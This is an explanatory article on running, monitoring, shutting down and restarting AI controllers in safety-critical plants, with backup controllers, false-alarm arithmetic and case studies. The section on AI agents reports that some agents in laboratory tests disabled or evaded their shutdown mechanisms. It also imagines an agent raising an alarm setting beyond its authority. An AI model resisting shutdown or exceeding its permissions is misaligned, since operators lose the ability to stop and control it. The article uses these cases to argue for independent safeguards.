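# Shutting down, repairing and restarting an AI that controls a safety-critical system, and the role of independent backup controls

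## What does it mean for an AI to control a safety-critical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include chemical plants, aircraft, hospital ventilators and city water supplies. Automatic equipment has run large parts of such systems for decades, mostly by fixed rules and formulas that an engineer can read and check. In the 2020s a few operators began to hand some of this work to learned models, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. A learned model can perform well for years and then encounter conditions that its training did not cover. The operators then have to take control away from it, keep the process safe while they repair the model, and decide whether to put it back in control. Their ability to do this depends largely on whether a second, simpler controller is already in place.

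Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure, that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid and keeping transport safe, and that people will have fewer chances to step in as it displaces human labour. They write that if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, customers might lose power and water. How likely that is depends a good deal on what equipment the AI can operate, and much of the AI now in plants cannot operate any.

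### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical process under control the *plant*, whether it is a tank, a vehicle, a reactor or the air supply of a cabin. A sensor measures the plant. A controller compares the measurement with a target, the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or pump, carries it out. The sensor then measures the plant's response, and the loop repeats, many times a second in an aircraft and perhaps every few minutes in a slow chemical process.

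The most common industrial controller is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It takes the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes the actuator command *u* as

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants and can predict fairly well from them how the loop will behave. An AI controller is a learned model or AI agent that takes over some or all of this computation, so its outputs set valves, motors or doses. Its behaviour is much harder to predict from its parameters, so engineers mostly have to test it to find out what it will do.

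A water tank makes a convenient running example. Suppose it has a floor area of 10 m², and the water must never rise above 10 m, because beyond that it spills into a room with people and live electrical equipment. An AI sets the inflow valve, which admits up to 2 m³ a minute when fully open. Consumers draw up to 1.5 m³ a minute. The AI is there because it forecasts demand and fills the tank when electricity for pumping is cheap. The level *h* follows

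A · dh/dt = q_in − q_out

where *A* is the floor area and the two *q* terms are the flows in and out. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level climbs 0.2 m a minute, so a tank at 8 m reaches its limit in ten minutes. The valve also needs two minutes to travel from fully open to shut, which will matter to anyone who has to close it in a hurry.

### Advice, setpoints and actuators

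An AI can have three kinds of authority over this tank. It can advise, by displaying a recommendation such as "open the valve to 40%", which an operator carries out or declines. It can change setpoints, by sending a target such as "hold the level at 7 m" to an ordinary PID loop that moves the valve. Or it can drive the actuator, by sending the valve position itself.

In the middle arrangement, the conventional loop can reject a setpoint of 11 m, and if the AI crashes, the loop can keep holding the last acceptable target. Google's AI for data-centre cooling similarly passes its outputs through a local control system. When the AI drives the valve directly, no lower-level controller regulates the level. If the AI crashes with the valve open, the valve may stay open and keep filling the tank.

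The most common type of AI on the market for these systems advises human operators. Emerson (2026), a large American automation supplier, launched five AI agents in July 2026 for its Ovation control platform, which runs power and water plants. One agent looks for the reason a steam turbine's start-up sequence has stalled, and another picks out the important alarms when hundreds arrive together. Emerson says operators always retain command. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, lists similar typical uses for the control room: spotting anomalies, predicting maintenance and recommending actions to operators.

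What the AI can move is one matter, and who has to approve the move is another. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes of oversight for AI in infrastructure:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed with a high-impact action until a person approves it.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over.
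- With the human out of the loop, it acts without routine supervision, inside fixed safety constraints. They give the example of balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow.
- With a human in command, people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works only inside them.

They expect real systems to switch between these modes or run several at once. With a person in the loop, the tank's valve doesn't move until that person acts, whereas a person on the loop has ten minutes or less to notice that something has gone wrong.

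### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Taking control away from an AI is easy if the plant can safely do nothing afterwards. A *safe state* is a condition in which the plant can remain for a stated time without harming anyone. For example, when the power to a metal-stamping press is cut, a spring-loaded brake stops the ram, and the press can stay stopped for a year. Engineers call such a design *fail-safe* because the machine reaches a safe state by stopping when something fails.

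An aircraft's control computers have to keep working until it lands, so designers of fly-by-wire aircraft install several and arrange for the flight to continue if one fails. A ventilator must also keep working when its patient cannot breathe unaided, since a few minutes without air can cause brain damage. Because stopping these systems would be dangerous, they need to be *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep working after a failure, though they may do so with reduced function. For instance, an automated insulin pump that loses its glucose readings can fall back to a fixed background dose, which is cruder than automatic dosing but far better than no insulin.

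Many plants fall between the press and the aircraft, and for these, whether a state counts as safe depends mainly on the "stated time" it must last. With its inflow valve shut, the example tank cannot overflow, but it can run dry. If the water stands at 9 m, the tank holds 90 m³, which lasts an hour at the maximum draw of 1.5 m³ a minute. The shut valve is therefore a safe state for only an hour if the tank supplies a hospital, but indefinitely if nobody's safety depends on the water. For a robotaxi, safety also depends on where it stops, because a halted car is in a safe state at the kerb but not on a railway crossing.

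### Three layers

It helps to distinguish the AI controller, the backup controller and the protection system, since people often call the last two together "the safety system". The *AI controller* runs the plant well in normal conditions. The *backup controller* is a separate, simpler controller that can keep the plant safe without the AI, though it may waste energy or make a poorer product. The *protection system* only acts when a limit is crossed, and then it forces the plant into a safe state.

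The tank's backup has its own level sensor and one rule: close the inflow valve when the water gets too near the limit. The tank can then supply water for an hour at full draw. A slightly better backup would reopen the valve when the level fell to about 5 m, and could keep the tank in service indefinitely, though without the AI's savings on electricity. The protection system is a float switch just below 10 m. When the water lifts the float, the switch cuts power to a second valve on the same pipe, and a spring closes that valve within seconds. The protection system should almost never act. If it does, both the AI and the backup have already let the level get too high, and someone should find out why before resetting it.

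The layers do different jobs, so one does not replace another. A plant with an AI and a protection system but no backup is safe from overflow, but it shuts down every time the AI goes wrong. That may be tolerable for a press, but not for a ventilator, because the shutdown itself endangers the patient. Standards bodies have also considered putting conventional equipment around a learned controller. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

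### Where AI has direct control now

The best-documented case is a distillation tower at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker. The tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global's 2026 conference coverage sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, reports that operators were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. PID loops and advanced process control (software that typically uses a mathematical model of the plant to coordinate several loops) had not fully solved this problem.

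ENEOS and Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. The engineers trained the model in a simulator built from plant data, and retrained it whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months the AI only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's distributed control system, the computer network that runs the conventional control loops. The AI then received direct control of the valves. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the case, said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits bounded its outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks (rules that block or force an action whatever the controller commands) stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

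The first test under direct control ran for 35 days in January and February 2022, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, this spared operators over 3,000 rounds of valve-setting. Yokogawa (2023) reported that over about a year the AI handled outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C and cut the steam used to hold the liquid level by 40%. The same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, and Sakura reported that by 2026 it had been in service for more than four years without model-related problems.

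That is a long record for a learned controller, and it deserves some weight. But all of it comes from the vendor and its customer, and neither account includes how often the rule-based limits had to hold the AI back, which would be the most informative number about safety. Four years without reported trouble might mean that the model is very good, that the limits often stopped its mistakes, or that nothing really unusual has happened to the tower.

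Sakura advises using AI only where conventional control falls short, which seems sensible because it leaves alone the PID loops that already work well. ENEOS chose its target this way, so when operators switch the AI off, they return to a conventional system that needed someone at the valves every 15 minutes. The interlocks can still stop the tower, but running it well without the AI depends on people, who get less practice the longer the AI works successfully.

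The second deployment is larger, but less has been published about it. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This stage uses an amine solvent to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide is lethal at low concentrations, so the process is safety-critical. The agents use the same learning algorithm as the ENEOS controller. Engineers trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In October 2025 Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

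AI control is also becoming an ordinary product feature. Yokogawa announced in a Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), that AI functions would come as standard in the version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026. Plants that would never have commissioned a research project may now have the option already installed.

Outside the process industries, robotaxis give learned software the widest authority. In 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities without a human driver, so the software controlled the steering, brakes and accelerator. Automated insulin delivery also relies on an algorithm, which reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every few minutes. Most commercial systems use conventional control algorithms, though, so they are better evidence about fallback modes than about learned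 controllers.

### From detection to return

When an AI controller goes wrong, the operators have to detect the fault, transfer control, keep the plant safe, repair the AI, and then return control to it.

Suppose the sensor that feeds the tank's AI sticks at 6 m. The AI keeps the valve open and the real level climbs. A *monitor*, the component that checks the plant and the AI's commands, reads a second sensor and finds the water at 9 m and rising. It triggers a *handover*, a transfer of control, here from the AI to the backup, which shuts the valve. If the tank supplies a hospital at full draw, the operators now have about an hour before the water runs out. They are unlikely to diagnose the faulty AI, correct it and test the correction in that time, so either someone has to work the valve by hand or the backup has to be able to regulate the level itself. The engineers can repair the AI without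 hurry only if the level stays under control throughout the repair. They can then decide whether to return control of the valve to the AI.

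## How can an AI controller fail, and when should it lose control?

In the tank example, the AI was working correctly. Its level sensor was stuck at 6 m, and opening the valve is a sensible response to that reading. Restarting the AI would not have helped, though a restart often fixes a software crash. Operators who see an open valve and a rising level can't tell at first whether a sensor has failed or the software has crashed, and they may have less than ten minutes to find out. Sorting failures by what operators can see and what they need to do therefore helps in deciding whether to take control away from the AI.

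| Failure | What operators see | Suitable trigger for a handover | Would restarting the same model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or a crash | No new commands | A timeout | Usually, unless the same input crashes it again |
| Frozen or late outputs | The same command repeated while the plant changes, or commands that lag behind it | An expiry time on every command | Often, if the software has hung or is overloaded |
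| Plausible but wrong commands | Normal-looking commands, and a plant moving towards a limit | A hard limit on the plant's measured condition | Rarely, since similar inputs tend to produce the same mistake |
| Slow drift as the plant changes | Gradually worse performance and more corrections by operators | A growing gap between the model's predictions and the plant's behaviour | No, the model needs new data |
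| Wrong commands caused by bad sensors | Readings that contradict each other or the laws of physics | Comparison with an independent measurement | No, the sensor needs repair |
| Tampered data, model or software | Possibly nothing, or an unexplained change to a file or setting | A failed integrity check, or a hard limit on the plant | No, and it may reload the attacker's version |
| An AI agent acting outside its authority | A command or settings change that the agent has no right to make | A permission check that blocks the action and cuts off access | Not reliably, since the agent could do the same again |

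A restart will probably fix only the first two kinds of failure, and even then something else has to run the plant while the software reloads. Operators often can't tell the other five apart until they diagnose the fault after shutdown.

### Crashes and late outputs

A crash is the easiest failure to detect because detecting it requires no information about the plant. The AI controller sends a signal at a fixed interval, and a timer called a watchdog triggers the handover if the signal stops. If the tank's AI sends a valve position every 30 seconds, the timer might run out after 90 seconds, which allows for a couple of lost messages.

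A watchdog can miss a frozen controller. One part of the program may keep sending the watchdog its signal after the part that computes commands has hung, so the valve keeps receiving the same "fully open" command. A better design stamps each command with the time of the sensor reading it was based on, so that the valve's local electronics can reject any command whose reading is too old.

Learned models are particularly prone to responding late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that the software and chips that run neural networks are designed for good average speed and don't guarantee a maximum delay. Delays can vary widely, especially when several networks share a processor. They tested their design on a small rover and on an inverted pendulum, which falls over if a correction comes too late. The tank could easily tolerate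 a delay that would topple the pendulum, so the timeout has to suit the system being controlled.

### Why a wrong command is harder to catch

A wrong command can arrive on time, in the right format and within the valve's range. For example, "fully open" is correct when the tank stands at 5 m and electricity is cheap, but dangerous when the tank stands at 9 m and nobody is drawing water. A monitor can tell these cases apart only if it has some information about the tank, and it would need to be at least as good a controller as the AI to judge every command correctly. Practical monitors therefore look for signs that often accompany a wrong command, or wait until its effect on the plant becomes visible.

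Learned models add to the difficulty because they produce an output for almost any input, even one unlike anything in their training. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a learned component should report "unknown" or "degraded" when its working assumptions fail, so that the next component doesn't receive a doubtful result without warning. This would help, but a model that is wrong about the plant may also be wrong about its own reliability, so its report can't be the only trigger for removing it from control.

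The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash involving a car that used learned software to interpret its sensors. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, METRO Magazine reported from the investigation's findings, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. A watchdog would have found nothing wrong, because the software was running the whole time. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to catch such errors, but was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable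 cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

Drift is hard to catch because the plant changes slowly while the model stays the same, so no single command looks bad. Suppose the tank's AI learned to forecast demand before a new housing estate joined the network. As families move in, its forecasts fall a little further short each month. A monitor that compares each month's forecast errors with the previous month's may never trigger, so it has to compare them with errors from a fixed period, such as the first three months after the engineers commissioned the AI.

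An attacker can produce the same gradual pattern on purpose. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026), a consultant's essay on industrial risk, describes how a manipulated AI could appear to work normally while moving a plant towards danger in small, plausible steps. It might raise the tank's target level from 7 m to 7.2 m, then to 7.4 m, and so on over several weeks. Checks on the size of each change would miss this, but a fixed limit on the water level would catch it.

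### What a monitor can check

That fixed limit, often called a hard limit, is the most robust check. It can be a single comparison, such as whether the water is above 9 m, and it works against all kinds of failure because it doesn't depend on why the level is high. However, it triggers late, when the AI has already used up much of the safety margin. The engineers have to set it low enough for the backup to act in time, which takes a separate calculation.

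Comparison with an independent measurement can give earlier warning, and that measurement doesn't always have to come from a second sensor of the same kind. If flow meters on the tank's pipes show 2 m³ a minute coming in and 0.5 m³ going out, the level must rise by 0.15 m a minute. After five minutes it should be 0.75 m higher, so a level sensor still reading 6 m is inconsistent with the flow meters. The mismatch doesn't yet show which instrument is faulty, but it is enough reason to stop relying on an AI that depends on one of them. CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to train staff to check an AI's output in a similar way, using vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses.

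Both checks assume that nobody has tampered with the measurement. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control in mobile-phone networks, examines what happens when an attacker does. It reports that earlier analyses treated a monitor's measurement errors as zero or random. Engineers can estimate the failure rate that random errors cause, but an attacker who controls the monitor's inputs may leave it unable to evaluate its switching condition. At least one measurement should therefore reach the monitor by a route that an intruder in the AI's network can't alter.

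A check for unfamiliar inputs is meant to act even earlier, before the plant has gone wrong. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called random network distillation, which trains one neural network to imitate the outputs of another that has random, fixed settings. The training uses only data from successful runs, so the imitation is close on familiar inputs but poor on unfamiliar ones, and the size of the mismatch measures how unfamiliar an input is.

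But an unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure, since a good model may handle it. Römer and colleagues therefore add a second sign, the model's uncertainty about what to do. At each step they draw a batch of possible actions from the model and measure how scattered they are. Their monitor raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the model's actions are uncertain.

A model can confidently do the wrong thing without showing either sign. For example, a robot can move smoothly through a familiar scene while making no progress on its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure. It uses one detector to look for erratic changes in the robot's planned actions, and a second model, which interprets images and text, to check whether the task is advancing. Similarly, an AI controlling the tank could hold a steady,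 reasonable-looking valve position while the hospital's supply runs down.

### What detection experiments have found

Most of these experiments use robot arms, often in simulation, where failures do little harm and researchers can repeat them hundreds of times. Their detection rates don't apply directly to a chemical plant, but the problems they uncover probably do, because any monitor has to detect failures accurately and early while raising few false alarms.

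A monitor can detect most failures under favourable conditions. In one setting tested in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that read signals inside the robot's model caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, typically 10 steps after the failure began. On a physical robot that handled two cups, the best version of the monitor caught only 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six that happened at the second cup but none of the four at the first, because those runs stopped before they reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognise. These runs are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but they suggest that a monitor could also miss failures in a plant, where serious failures are rare and the next one may be of a new kind.

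A monitor can also be accurate but slow. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of checks for unfamiliar conditions, the detector that best distinguished abnormal from normal behaviour raised its alarm about 272 steps late on average. Its threshold was the highest score in the normal validation data, and many abnormal scores stayed below that until late in the run. When the fault was a delay in the sensor readings, the fastest detector was about 73 steps late, but it distinguished abnormal from normal behaviour hardly better than guessing. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), an established monitor also raised its alarm after the failure began in three of four settings, and in one of them it was late by 27% of the length of the run. A language model marked when each failure began, so the accuracy of these timings depends on its judgement.

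How much a late alarm helps depends on what recovery actions are available. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RESCUE* by saving the complete state of a simulated robot every few steps and restarting it from each saved point, over 128,000 times in all. Among 66 failed runs by one of the two robot models, they found only 14 with a saved point from which the model would probably have succeeded if left to continue. The number rose to 34 when they could also use a simple recovery routine, in which the arm paused, let go if necessary and backed away.

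The last such point typically came around step 44 without the recovery routine and step 64 with it. One monitor timed how long the arm had gone without moving. It caught 88% of the failures but raised its alarm at step 133 on average, so its detection rate alone overstates how useful it was.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring monitors. Every failed run in their data ended at the time limit, so elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When they scored only the early part of each run, the stalled-arm monitor's score fell from 0.98 to 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A plant choosing a monitor by its published score should ask how early in a failure that score applies.

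### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the tank's monitor makes one check a minute, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That sounds strict. But a year has 525,600 minutes, so

525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year,

or about ten a week. If the AI really fails once a year and the monitor always catches it, one alarm in 527 is genuine. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.8% of the time, and after a few months many operators would do more or less that. False alarms often come in clusters, so 526 alarms may amount to fewer separate interruptions, but the proportion stays poor. This is why CISA and its partners tell operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often true ones occur. The false-alarm rate means little by itself.

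The Washington Metro had this problem with conventional automation. In June 2009 one of its trains ran into the back of a stationary train, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that faulty track circuits had caused the automatic train control system to lose detection of the stopped train. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported from the investigation that the system was producing about 8,000 false track alarms a week at the time, or about one every 76 seconds. An NTSB investigator said publicly that control-centre staff ignored the alarms because there were so many (Tyson 2010, *Washington Post*). Their reaction did not depend on what kind of equipment was raising the alarms.

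Switching to the backup automatically avoids relying on a tired operator, but the tank then has 526 needless handovers a year. How much harm these do depends on what each alarm triggers. In the *RESCUE* experiments, the penalty for stopping and resetting the robot was large compared with the penalty for letting a failed run time out. Even a detector that caught every failure would therefore have done more harm than good if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. In the two main test conditions, none of the real monitors reliably did better than leaving the robot alone. Sending the same alarms to the recovery routine instead of triggering a full reset cut the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13.

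The first of those results is less discouraging for safety-critical plants than it sounds, because the failures in that study only wasted time. If a failure can electrocute someone, many needless handovers are worth accepting. The second result probably applies better to such plants. Engineers can make the monitor sensitive if the tank's backup can hold the level for days with no loss except cheap electricity. But if every alarm cuts off a hospital's water, they will feel pressure to raise the threshold, and they will miss more real failures as a result.

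### Waiting for a second sign

The tank's monitor will raise fewer false alarms if it triggers only after several bad checks in a row. If false alarms are independent of each other, requiring two bad checks cuts the expected number from 526 a year to about one every two years, and requiring three cuts it to one in roughly 1,900 years. The last figure is not credible, because real false alarms are far from independent. A sticky sensor or an unusual week of weather will produce many bad checks in succession.

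Each extra check also takes a minute, during which the water can rise 0.2 m. That delay is acceptable at 6 m but much less so at 9.5 m, since the valve needs two minutes to close.

Römer and colleagues tested how the period over which a monitor adds up its scores affects failure detection, using three simulated and two real robot tasks. When the monitor judged each moment separately, it flagged most successful runs as failures. Adding up scores over a short window of recent steps removed many of these false alarms but delayed warnings slightly. Adding up scores over the entire run made detection much slower, and it identified failures mostly because failed runs lasted longer.

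In the Tempe crash, the delay was part of the design. Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes how the feature delayed any planned braking for one second while it alerted the driver. At 39 mph, the speed at impact, a car travels about 17 m in that time. Braking during that second might only have made the collision less severe, but the engineers had given it up for a smoother ride and relied on the driver, who wasn't watching the road, to compensate.

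Requiring two different signs works in much the same way. It helps most when the signs have different causes, such as a level reading and a flow calculation, since two sensors on the same faulty power supply may go wrong together. Römer and colleagues compared an alarm that needed both of their signs with one that needed either. Averaged over their five tasks, the results were:

| Rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
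|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Both signs, strict threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either sign, strict threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The monitor that caught every failure did so by raising an alarm almost immediately on nearly every run. None of these combinations would be acceptable as the only trigger in a plant that runs day and night. For general use, Römer and colleagues prefer the rule that requires both signs, but they suggest the rule that requires either sign where a failure could endanger people.

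Some newer methods let the designer limit false alarms over a whole period of operation, which is closer to what operators care about than a rate per check. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gathers evidence at each step against a learned safety condition. As long as the condition holds, the chance of any alarm during an episode stays below a limit the designer chooses. Römer and colleagues prove a similar bound for some versions of their monitor, but note that the bound doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

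Monitors may also miss targets like these on new data. Monitors that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set for 5% false alarms produced about 7% in several cases and 26.5% in one. The tank's operators would do better to measure the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on their own plant for a few months, logging its alarms without acting on them.

It also makes sense to require less evidence for a handover when less time is left. At 6 m, the system can wait for three bad checks or a second warning sign before responding to an unfamiliar input, and the response might only be to call an operator. Above 9 m, one credible reading from the independent sensor should be enough to remove the AI's control of the valve. A late or missing command should trigger a handover at any level, since a well-chosen timeout seldom gives a false alarm. CISA and its partners recommend that operators set such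 thresholds for returning to non-AI control in advance. They also warn that when an AI acts directly on a plant, problems can escalate before anyone notices.

### When the AI is an agent

An AI agent, which can plan its own steps and use software tools, may cause trouble without sending a bad command to any valve. Suppose engineers ask an agent to reduce nuisance alarms at the tank, and its login also allows it to edit alarm settings. The agent raises the high-level alarm from 9 m to 9.9 m. The water is at 6 m and the sensor readings all match, so no check on the plant's condition will trigger. Only a permissions check, which compares what the agent did with what the operators authorised it to do, can catch this. CISA and its partners advise giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, which makes such a change traceable. Koelemij would prevent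 the change by giving an AI no means of altering shutdown logic or trip settings, or of bypassing an independent safeguard.

In laboratory tests, some AI agents have disabled or worked around their shutdown mechanism, in some cases after testers had told them to allow the shutdown. The stop mechanism must therefore work without the AI's cooperation. A stop button that sends the AI a request to close the valve and exit would fail if the AI did not comply or had crashed. In the design that Nesti and colleagues tested, the monitor, the simple controller and the connection to the actuators all run in a part of the computer isolated from the AI. To take over, the monitor disconnects the AI's output and passes the simple controller's commands to the actuators instead.

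## Why must the backup be separate, and how separate?

A backup controller is useful only if it still works when the AI has failed. Suppose the tank's AI has a 1% chance of failing dangerously in any month, and its backup has a 1% chance of being out of order in the same month. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both happening is 0.01 × 0.01 a month, or about once in 830 years.

Suppose the engineers save money by connecting the backup to the AI's level sensor. If that sensor sticks at 6 m, the AI keeps the valve open and the backup's rule for closing it never triggers. Only the float switch can then prevent a flood. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables both the main system and its backup.

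### The beta factor

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with a simple model. Take two systems, or channels, that each fail with probability *p*, and let *β* (beta) be the share of those failures that have a common cause. Then

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers unrelated failures that happen to coincide, so their probabilities multiply. The second covers the shared causes, which need to occur only once to disable both channels. With *p* = 0.01 per month, the results are:

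| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Unrelated failures coincide | A shared cause disables both | Total | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 830 years |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 420 years |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 77 years |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8 years |

When one failure in ten has a common cause, the pair is about 11 times more likely to fail than if you simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities. A third channel of the same kind hardly helps, since the shared causes disable that one too. In 2007, for example, one fault took down the redundant Russian control computers on the International Space Station. In the two-channel example, adding a third channel lowers the probability of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, while halving β, the share of failures with a common cause, lowers it to 0.00059. The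 money is therefore better spent on removing shared causes than on adding copies.

The model treats the two channels as alike, but an AI and a simple backup are different. For them, the important figure is the chance that the backup is out of order when the AI fails. Engineers can estimate β for pumps or relays from failure records, but a new AI controller has no such records. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a particular plant will flood.

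### What the AI and its backup may share

| Shared item | How one fault could disable both | Separation that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The same input triggers the same bug in both | Separately written software, preferably with a simpler task |
| Training data or simulator | Both models misjudge the same unusual condition | Fixed rules that engineers derive from the plant's physics |
| Sensors | A stuck level sensor misleads both | A second sensor, preferably of a different type |
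| Power | A failed supply stops both | A separate supply with its own battery |
| Network | A failed network switch cuts both off from the valve | Direct wiring from the backup to its sensor and the valve |
| Cloud provider | An outage or a suspended account stops both | A backup that runs on site without an internet connection |
| Maintenance staff | A technician makes the same calibration error twice | Different people for each system, or a check by a second person |
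| Credentials | A stolen password lets an intruder change both | Separate accounts, and a physical key for changes to the backup |

Shared login access and network access are easy to miss because they don't appear on a wiring diagram. An AI agent with an administrator's login poses the same problem as a stolen password, since the agent could alter its own backup by mistake. Even the last layer of defence needs to be separated from the network. In 2017, attackers put malware, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

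The AI and the backup will share some things however carefully engineers separate them. If the tank's inflow valve jams open, neither can close it, so the float switch acts on a second valve. Both also depend on the equipment that switches control from the AI to the backup, and on the engineers' beliefs about the plant. If the tank spills at 9.8 m but somebody measured a higher level, every layer may act too late.

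Partial separation can be a reasonable compromise where space is short. Nesti and colleagues ran their AI and its simple backup on a single chip because small robots often can't carry two computers. They used a hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, to divide the chip's processors and memory between the two. This can keep the backup running when the AI's software crashes or an intruder takes it over, but a burnt-out chip would stop both. A water tank has room for a separate backup controller, so its engineers have less reason to accept that risk.

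### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023 the British air traffic company NATS lost its main flight-planning system and its backup within about 20 seconds. Both were conventional software, without AI, that extracted the British part of each flight's route and passed it to the controllers' workstations. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

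The software had to work out where the flight would leave UK airspace. It selected the waypoint DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL is also the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which was the waypoint in the airline's original plan, so the flight appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived. The main system raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan, reached the same result and disconnected itself too.

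The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms. But they ran the same software on identical hardware, so the separation did not protect against a software fault.

Restarting did not help either. The flight plan stayed at the front of the queue, and whenever engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down. NATS did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer's engineers then found the solution in about half an hour, by their own estimate. According to its investigation, NATS lost automatic processing at 08:32 and restored it at 14:32. In the meantime, staff entered flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. To keep traffic within that capacity, NATS and the European network manager restricted departures, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

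The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, so the shutdown worked as a fail-safe measure. But the backup did not keep the service running, and the panel found that the disruption affected over 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

NATS told the panel that its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, use different software for the main system and the backup. It said the main obstacle to doing this more widely was the cost of developing, integrating and assuring the extra software. The backup for flight plans was mainly meant to cover hardware failures. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had just stopped the main system. Discarding the flight plan would also have been risky, because later messages may amend earlier ones.

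An AI controller and its backup could fail in the same way if the backup inherits the AI's message queue, stored memory or last input. The tank's backup can avoid this more easily because it can ignore the AI's history and take a fresh reading from its own sensor.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

A backup running different software would probably have kept processing the flight plans. The Space Shuttle's backup computer ran separately written software to guard against this kind of failure. How much protection this gives depends on how often programmers working separately make the same mistakes.

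Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

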